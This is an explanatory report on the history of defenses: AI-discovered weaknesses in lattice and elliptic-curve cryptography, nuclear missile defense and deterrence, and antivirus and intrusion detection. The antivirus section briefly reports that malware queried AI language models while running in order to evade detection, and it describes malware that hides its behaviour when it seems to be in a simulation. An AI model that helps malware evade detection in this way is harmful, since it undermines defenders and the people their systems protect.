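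The November results came closer to systems in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on the learning with errors problem, in which an attacker must solve many linear equations that contain small random errors. To keep keys short, both standards give the equations a regular structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical.

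"Hard" here refers to how the work grows with the problem's size, *n*. The new algorithm's work grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. In the simplest case, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*^(log *n*) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². These figures show only the rate of growth. The real algorithm has such large constants that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month. The panel also points out that the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components for more security, so the favorable growth rate gives attackers little advantage.

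The older attacks on ML-KEM are therefore still better, though they are also far too slow to be practical. CIRG expects others to improve the new algorithm but does not know whether they can make it practical. It still advises organizations to continue switching to post-quantum encryption, since a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that NIST has also chosen a backup for ML-KEM, HQC, which uses different mathematics.

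Learning with errors also faced new attacks that run on ordinary computers. OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems, and researchers used the result to derive slightly faster attacks on structured problems. Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write out one such derivation in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. The resulting attack is faster than existing methods only at astronomical problem sizes.

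| Scheme | AI result in 2026 | Did people rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Key found in under four hours | No, test version |
| HAWK-512 | Security cut from 128 bits to at most 108 | No, candidate standard |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Known attack 200 to 800 times faster | No, but they rely on the full version |
| SpoC | New attack that recovers keys | Not a standard |
| KINDI | Error in security proof | Not a standard |
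| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Quantum attack with better growth, far slower in practice | Yes |

### The undisclosed weakness

In October Birch wrote that AI had made some progress in breaking codes, but not where it mattered most. Six weeks later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other U.S. agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the November results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security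 Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

None of these organizations has named the affected schemes. Outsiders have focused on elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, especially P-256, which much of the internet uses. The best published attack on such a curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that AI has found a much faster attack, because the NSA told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Schneier added on his blog that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can read the traffic.

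The NSA's list is weaker evidence of a new attack than it looks. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, and that leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. Google's behavior is stronger evidence. On 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites. Google named no other algorithm and gave no explanation. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom the government briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

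Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, it would have had a secret lead, as it did with DES, but this time it would have left the public exposed. Only people with access to classified information can know. The AI companies have withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders also cannot tell how long either company has known about the weaknesses or how soon another laboratory might find them. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that early testing gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

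Defenders now have a replacement ready, which the German navy never had for Enigma. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended. From 1 January, the NSA's rules for national security systems require most newly bought equipment to support the new algorithms, a deadline reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Soghoian worries that a hurried change will cause outages. Valsorda would replace key agreement first, because attackers could later decrypt traffic they have already recorded, but he no longer thinks that signatures can wait.

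Unlike a programming error, a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every correct implementation, so every device that uses the algorithm needs a new one. A browser can get it in an ordinary update, but other equipment may have its cryptography built into the hardware. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warns some products on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

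## Nuclear weapons and missile defense, 1945–2026

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a much longer head start than gas or chaff gave their first users. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Japan had almost no way to stop another bomb, and it announced its surrender on 15 August. The Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan in the week of the bombings, and historians disagree about whether that or the bombs did more to bring about the surrender. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, with help from spies in the American project.

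The American government never used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet program, though some people wanted it to. Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

Historians give several reasons for the restraint, including how few bombs the United States had. David Alan Rosenberg, working from declassified records, counted 9 in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. The military stored them in pieces, and a crew of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. American planners also doubted that bombs alone would win a war. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect the Soviet Union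 to surrender, and Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

Washington also thought it had more time. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date. And an unprovoked attack on a recent ally would have horrified many Americans. Instead, the US government proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946.

A shortage of bombs best explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early years. By 1949 it had about 170 bombs, and its mistaken forecast of when the Soviets would build their own probably mattered more, since few leaders start a war over a threat they expect in four years. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but again it held back.

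### Intercepting a missile in flight

Both superpowers soon had similar rockets, radars and warheads, yet neither could protect its cities. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can fly the 11,000 kilometers from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes. Its warhead is about a meter long and moves at more than 7 kilometers a second. A defender can try to stop the missile during any of three phases of its flight, which the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines for North Korean missiles.

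| Phase | Duration | What helps the defender | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Bright exhaust, and all warheads still on one rocket | The interceptor must start nearby and almost at once |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Time for more than one shot | Light decoys travel exactly like warheads |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air strips away light decoys | Each interceptor site protects only a small area |

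Time is the main problem in the boost phase. North Korea's solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns out quickly, and an interceptor must hit it within 145 seconds of launch to protect the whole continental United States. Calculating where to aim from sensor data takes about 45 of those seconds. In the remaining 100 seconds, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometers a second covers less than 500 kilometers, and it has to chase the missile inland over China. The older, liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 allows 195 seconds, but if commanders take 30 of them to decide whether to fire, the interceptor loses about 120 kilometers of reach. Interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia.

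Interceptors in orbit could reach missiles deep inside a country, but they circle the Earth, so nearly all of them are out of range when a missile rises. The American Physical Society calculates that the defender would need at least 1,600 interceptors to stop one Hwasong-18, and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together.

### Decoys, multiple warheads and blinded radars

Bombers in the Second World War soon left their chaff behind because air slowed the light metal strips almost at once. In space there is no air, so an aluminum-coated balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path. The attacker can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or hide the warhead in a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. Pieces of the spent rocket make the warhead even harder to identify. All of these objects appear as points of light to an American interceptor's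 sensor until a few seconds before impact.

Defenders might tell warheads from decoys by watching them for a long time with several kinds of sensor at once, as the U.S. National Academies recommended in 2012. The Pentagon instead chose smaller improvements to its existing system. North Korea has not yet shown such decoys in a successful long-range test, but American intelligence agencies believe it has probably developed some.

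Multiple warheads make the defender's work harder still. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried three warheads and could aim them at different targets, and some later Soviet missiles carried ten. Once a missile has released its warheads, the defender needs at least one interceptor for each. A single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads in total, according to figures cited in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) by Lamb and Grego, the two physicists who led the American Physical Society's study.

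An attacker can also target the radars. Those near the attacker are within range of its shorter-range missiles, and a nuclear explosion in space can blind others from far away. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometers across, which would weaken and bend radio waves. In 1963 the Defense Department found that much smaller and thinner clouds threw off radar estimates of position by an average of 4 kilometers. The signal loss falls with the square of the frequency, so a radar at 10 gigahertz loses a hundredth as much as one at 1 gigahertz. But the large radars that track missiles for the United States use low frequencies.

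### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose an enemy launches 1,000 warheads and the defense stops each one with a probability of 95 percent. Then

- the number that arrive is, on average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, and
- the chance that none arrives is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

A defense with a 95 percent chance of stopping each warhead has a 60 percent chance of stopping all of them in an attack of ten. In an attack of 1,000, its chance of stopping them all is about the same as the chance of tossing 74 heads in a row. To have an even chance of stopping all 1,000, it would need a success rate of 99.93 percent.

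This calculation assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others. A defense that stops all 1,000 warheads on 95 days out of 100 and none on the other five would also let 50 through on average.

Extra shots also help less when they can all fail for the same reason. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four independent shots have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.45⁴). But if the defender mistakes a balloon for the warhead, all four go to the balloon. The American plan is to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors, enough for 11 objects at four each, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys could use up all of them.

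### Nitze's criteria

In 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, said the United States should deploy a missile defense only if it worked, could survive an attack on itself, and was "cost-effective at the margin". According to a press clipping from the Reagan Library (2025), this last condition meant that overwhelming the defense had to cost the Soviets more than maintaining it cost the United States (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). Otherwise the enemy could answer each improvement by building more missiles, and both countries would spend more without the defender becoming any safer.

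Reagan adopted the cost condition as policy that May. According to a document in the State Department's historical series, the criteria shielded the program from the charge that it was destabilizing, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was never enthusiastic about them, least of all about cost-effectiveness. Supporters outside the government thought the condition was within reach. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged, and noted that costs change with technology.

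Recent estimates for interceptors in orbit favor the attacker overwhelmingly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, as *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports. If the enemy adds one missile to such an attack, the defender needs roughly 780 more satellites and must replace them three times in 20 years:

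- 780 × 4 × $22 million = about $69 billion.

Even if the added missile cost $1 billion, the ratio would be 69. Cheaper launches would have to cut the cost of each satellite by a factor of 69 just to bring the ratio down to 1.

### From Safeguard to the ground-based interceptors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. They feared that larger defenses would lead both to build more missiles. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

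The American site, Safeguard, protected missile silos in North Dakota. Silos are much easier to defend than cities, because a country can lose half of them and still retaliate. Safeguard became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut it down within months, after spending about $6 billion. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions could have blinded its own radar. A Soviet attack with multiple warheads could have exhausted the 100 interceptors or destroyed the radar that guided them. Safeguard would therefore have failed Nitze's test of survivability as well as his test of cost.

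On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on lasers, interceptors in orbit and other new weapons to protect the whole country from missiles. In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a secret White House directive on how officials should describe the program, he argued that new technology might let both countries rely less on the threat of retaliation. He also wanted deep cuts in nuclear arms, but Soviet negotiators replied that they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's work quotes a private note in which Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, admitted that reconciling the two aims was difficult, since both were "articles of faith with the President". The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI in ten years and deployed no defense against ICBMs.

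In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build a small defense against countries such as North Korea. He set a deadline of 2004, and the Pentagon exempted the program from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them. It installed most of the interceptors before their design had ever hit a target. Today 40 stand in silos in Alaska and 4 in California. Each cost about $70 million and releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

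Between 1999 and 2024 the interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent. The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. Planners scheduled every successful test for a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. Any decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and the crew had programmed that difference into the interceptor beforehand. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several missiles at once.

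### Physicists and advocates

The American Physical Society concluded that the ground-based interceptors cannot reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years. It estimated that the United States had spent more than $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, on missile defense since 1957.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the interceptors, rejected a similar conclusion in the study's first version. The Pentagon's testing office takes a position between the two, believing that the full system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists largely accept this for the simplest attacks. The main disagreement is over whether North Korea's countermeasures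 will stay simple, and its tests of maneuvering warheads on shorter-range missiles suggest that they won't.

Advocates of missile defense also argue that it is useful even if it can't stop every warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* emphasizes that defenses give leaders time and options in a crisis and help deter attacks. Without any defense, Russia or China might threaten to fire a few missiles, hoping the United States would give way rather than start an all-out war. A modest defense would force them to threaten a much larger attack, which would be more likely to bring full retaliation. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, faults the Obama administration for giving up defenses against such coercive strikes.

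This is a reasonable case for some defense, and the physicists deliberately left it outside their study. But the existing system is far too small for the purpose. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate by advocates that a coercive strike could involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. At four interceptors per warhead, the United States would need 240 even if the enemy used no decoys.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

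In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia and China. He named it Golden Dome, and in May he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching his order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for about 60 percent. That system could engage only an attack by a regional power such as North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, and CBO adds, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that "'fully engage' is not the same as 'fully defeat'." A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it.

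General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and argues that outside estimates misunderstand the design. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it. In September 2026, Guetlein described a narrower plan than the one Trump ordered. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will combine existing weapons by 2028 to defend against North Korea and similar states, and against surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, with lasers and other new technology, is planned by 2035.

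Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors and will begin flight tests in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defense in a special bill in 2025, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September 2026 that the further $18 billion Trump wants for Golden Dome is unlikely to pass. Guetlein had warned a month earlier that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority, according to Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026).

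### Conventional missiles

Supporters of Golden Dome often point to Israel, whose defenses have saved many lives, though many weapons still get through. Iron Dome, its system against short-range rockets, reportedly disables 80 to 90 percent of those it engages. An interceptor costs roughly $50,000 and a homemade rocket a few hundred dollars, so the cost-exchange ratio is around 100. Israel can afford this because it is far richer than the groups firing the rockets, and because it does not shoot at rockets that will land in empty fields.

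On 13 April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Israel and its allies intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest, and about ten hit their targets, mostly air bases, where they did little damage. A former financial adviser to the Israeli military estimated that the night's defense cost more than $1 billion, much more than the attack had cost Iran.

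In a twelve-day war in June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said it stopped about 86 percent of those it tried to intercept, and missiles that got through killed about 30 people. American forces reportedly used about a quarter of their stock of THAAD interceptors, which cost about $13 million each. Israel could bear the deaths and the damage, but its allies could not have kept firing interceptors at that rate for long.

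The same leakage would be fatal against nuclear weapons. If ten warheads were headed for ten large cities, a defense with an 86 percent chance of stopping each one would have only a 22 percent chance (0.86¹⁰) of stopping them all. On average 1.4 would get through, and the American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major city could kill a million people. An ICBM would also be harder to stop than Iran's missiles because its warhead flies more than twice as fast and can travel among decoys in space.

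### Deterrence in place of defense

Nobody has neutralized the nuclear missile. One that reached a city today would do as much damage as it would have in 1960. The superpowers avoided nuclear war mainly by convincing each other that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. In *Address by Secretary of State Haig*, Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, explained that the risk of war had to outweigh any possible gain.

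The threat of retaliation was credible only if enough weapons could survive a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both put missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not find all at once, and each built more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

An imperfect missile defense can weaken mutual deterrence, because it is most useful to whoever strikes first. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an enemy destroys 900 of them on the ground. If the enemy can also intercept 95 percent of the remaining 100, only 5 will reach it, compared with 50 if the country had fired all 1,000 first. A country that fears such an attack has good reason to build more missiles, even if the other side says its interceptors are purely defensive. China appears to be building several hundred new missile silos. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone,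 both meant to get around American defenses.

Deterrence requires an attacker who can be identified and who has something to lose, which is one reason to doubt that it would work on an AI. It also requires that neither side mistake a false alarm for an attack. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet warning satellite to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

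## Antivirus software and intrusion detection, from the 1980s

### Signatures and viruses that changed form

Petrov had to judge one alarm in one night, whereas antivirus software checks files on hundreds of millions of computers. At that scale, even a tiny rate of false alarms produces a great many of them. Antivirus makers have had to catch more malicious software, or malware, without blocking the harmless programs that people need.

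A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote one for a class demonstration in 1983, and his adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested the name. By the end of the decade, companies were selling scanners that searched files for signatures, which are short sequences of bytes that occur in a known virus and, ideally, in no harmless program. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte sequences, so a harmless file will almost never contain a particular one by chance.

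Signatures are weak against new viruses because somebody has to capture a virus before anyone can write a signature for it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which spread by itself over the internet, reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. No company could have analyzed it and sent out a signature that fast. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

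Virus writers also learned to change a virus's appearance. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already described a virus that inserts useless statements between its own instructions each time it copies itself. With 20 gaps and a choice of four useless statements for each, it can take 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, forms. From around 1990, some viruses also encrypted most of their own code with a new key in each copy. Scanner makers responded by running a suspect program inside a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, then looking for the usual signature. Attackers then wrote malware that did nothing harmful when it seemed to be running in a simulation.

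### Cohen's proof

Cohen proved that no program can recognize every virus without error. Suppose that a program D always decides correctly whether another program is a virus. Someone can then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing, so D has raised a false alarm.
- If D classifies P as harmless, P infects other programs, so D has missed a virus.

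D is wrong about P either way, so a perfect D cannot exist.

The proof applies only to detectors that must be right about every possible program. A detector can still catch every virus if its users accept false alarms, or avoid all false alarms if they accept missing some viruses. Cohen recommended tolerating both kinds of error to catch a large number of viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) showed that a computer can answer a weaker question, about the risk a program poses, for a large class of program behaviors. Defenders can also avoid the problem by allowing only approved programs to run, as Apple largely does on the iPhone, though this makes it harder for people to share software.

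Cohen also thought that for any particular virus, some detector could catch it. That is true of a virus with a fixed form, but in 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM described a form-changing virus that no program can detect in all its forms without also flagging something harmless. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses this result alongside Cohen's proof. Neither result has mattered much in practice, because ordinary malware gets past ordinary scanners for simpler reasons.

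### From appearance to behavior

Heuristic scanners add up a program's suspicious features, such as code that modifies other programs, and raise an alarm when the total is high enough. Behavioral detectors watch what a program does while it runs. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It may look different in every attack, but it always has to encrypt the files, so a behavioral detector can stop it when it starts rewriting thousands of documents.

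But legitimate programs do many of the same things. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition. A backup program may likewise read and encrypt thousands of documents.

In the 2010s, security companies began training classifiers on millions of harmless and malicious files. Such a classifier can flag a previously unseen file that resembles known malware. But an attacker who can keep altering a file and retesting it may eventually find a version that passes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 some malware queried AI language models while it was running in order to evade detection.

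### Products that attackers can buy

Cohen's program P calls the detector before it acts. Attackers can do much the same by hand, because security companies sell their products openly. An attacker can install the leading products, test new malware against them, and release it only when none of them detects it. The Germans learned how chaff worked only after the British had used it, but with antivirus software the defender has to reveal the countermeasure before the attack begins.

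Some criminals sold this testing as a service. From about 2009 to 2016, Scan4You let its customers check files against dozens of antivirus products without alerting the products' makers. According to American prosecutors, one customer used it to test malware that later helped steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer. In 2018, a court sentenced one of Scan4You's operators to 14 years in prison.

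Defenders have an advantage because they can learn from one another's losses. Suppose an attacker sends the same file to 1,000 customers of a security company, ten an hour, and the company recognizes it and updates every customer within two hours. About 20 customers are exposed and 980 are protected. The attacker can respond by changing the file for each victim, which is one reason companies moved from matching known file signatures toward detecting suspicious behavior. Many companies now also keep part of the detector on their own servers, so an attacker who tests malware against the full product gives the company a sample.

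### Denning's model and the base-rate problem

An intruder with a stolen password may not need any malware, so defenders also look for unusual activity by apparently legitimate users. In 1987, Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, published an influential model for detecting such activity. A system based on the model records who did what to which file or program, builds a profile of each user's normal behavior, and reports large departures from it.

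The system can keep a running average and standard deviation (a measure of how much values usually vary) for a quantity such as the number of files a user opens in a day. It might then raise an alarm at any value more than four standard deviations from the average. At most 1 in 16 values (1/4²) can be that far from the average, whatever their distribution. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 1 in 16,000 are.

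Even 1 in 16,000 may be too many. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers produce a million records of activity a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to intrusions. If the detector flags a share *d* of those records and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are right is

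- 0.00002*d* / (0.00002*d* + 0.99998*f*).

A detector that catches every intrusion has *d* = 1. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it flags 20 intrusion records and 10 harmless ones in a day, so only two-thirds of its alarms are right. Harmless records are so much more common that even a very small share of them can outnumber the intrusion records.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right if the detector catches everything | If it catches 70% |
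|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms at the bell curve's rate of 1 in 16,000, about 24 percent of its alarms would be correct. The same calculation applies to banks that score card payments for fraud.

Axelsson believed that people would stop responding to alarms if half of them were false. His evidence came from power stations and other industrial plants, since nobody had tested this in computer security. When he compared published tests with his requirement, the anomaly detectors, which work on Denning's principle, raised at least ten times too many false alarms. The best signature-based systems came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks.

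Combining evidence can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose two detectors each catch 70 percent of intrusions and have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent and staff respond only when both raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 in a million, and 91 percent of alarms are correct, up from 1.4 percent with one detector. But the pair catches only 49 percent of intrusions. In practice, the errors are also not independent, since an administrator doing unusual but legitimate work may set off both detectors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) nevertheless advises defenders to look for connections among events rather than review alarms one by one.

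### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has published the longest well-known series on the median number of days between a break-in and its detection. The figures up to 2024 come from its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

| Year | Median days unnoticed | Cases in which the victim noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
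| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Part of this decline is due to extortionists announcing themselves rather than to better defense. In 2025, attackers were the first to inform the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases. Suppose spies always go unnoticed for 100 days and extortionists always send a ransom note after five. If extortion rises from 40 to 60 percent of cases, the median dwell time falls from 100 days to five, even though no defender has improved. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* made this point about the 2021 figures.

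Defenders also seem to have improved. When victims discovered intrusions themselves, the median time to discovery fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 in 2024. The share of intrusions that lasted more than a year fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 7.5 percent in 2024. Ransom notes cannot explain the first change, though criminals who move faster are probably easier to notice.

The series also leaves out some intrusions. A Mandiant vice president said in CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier* that a company that finds a breach and shuts it down within days would not appear in the statistics. That omission makes defenders look worse than they are. Intrusions that nobody discovers are also missing, which has the opposite effect.

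Defenders may detect an intrusion quickly and still be too late. In 2022, criminals who specialized in breaking in took a median of more than eight hours to hand their access to another group, often one that used ransomware. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Defenders who got an alarm about a minor infection used to have hours to respond before the more dangerous group arrived.

Spies, by contrast, have been staying longer in the networks they break into. The median espionage intrusion in 2025 lasted 122 days, and intrusions using a program called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393. The intruders favored routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary detection software. Many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, they could no longer see how it had begun.

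### What ransomware costs

Estimates of ransomware losses differ widely because they measure different things. The FBI counted $32.3 million in losses for 2025, according to the security news site Security Point Break (2026). The FBI acknowledges that this is too low, since many victims never report an attack or don't say how much they lost. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments that year, 25 times as much. Ransom payments also exclude most of the damage. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

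Ransomware gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but their income hardly changed. Chainalysis had traced $892 million for 2024 and expected its 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identified more payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63 to 29 percent, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. The number of attacks is uncertain because gangs can exaggerate their claims, but the payments leave records on public ledgers.

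Attackers have also found ways to avoid the defender's software altogether. In 2021 a gang called CL0P exploited a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer product and stole data from more than 100 of the company's customers. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that the exploit cost a few hundred thousand dollars, that nearly a quarter of the victims paid, and that the gang earned tens of millions. In such campaigns the attack often takes place entirely outside the victim's network, so the victim's detectors cannot observe it. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, believes that these campaigns have since become less profitable.

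Others deceive people directly. In email phishing, a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving an attacker access. Phishing's share of the intrusions Mandiant investigated fell from 22 percent in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025 as automated filters improved, while the share from fraudulent phone calls rose to 11 percent. Coveware warned in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) that several gangs were calling and emailing senior partners at law firms, and predicted that they would reach most of the 100 largest American firms.

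### The CrowdStrike failure, July 2024

Detection software needs deep access to a computer and frequent updates, so a mistake by its maker can do as much damage as an attack. In April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee made its software treat an essential Windows file as a virus, and computers around the world began restarting repeatedly.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behavior. The file referred to 21 input values, but the detection program supplied only 20. A bug in CrowdStrike's checks let the faulty file through, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. The program runs in the core of the operating system and loads as the computer starts. This design makes it hard for malware to disable the program, but it also caused many computers to crash again at every restart, so staff had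 to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies directly lost $5.4 billion, about twice the estimated damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

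The file reached so many computers because CrowdStrike had designed its system to give every customer new protection at once. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have failed. The company has since adopted staged releases for these files. Staging leaves the last customers to receive a file exposed to a new attack for longer, but most attacks don't spread as fast as Slammer did. Cohen had suggested another precaution in 1984, when he argued that users should not all rely on the same defense.

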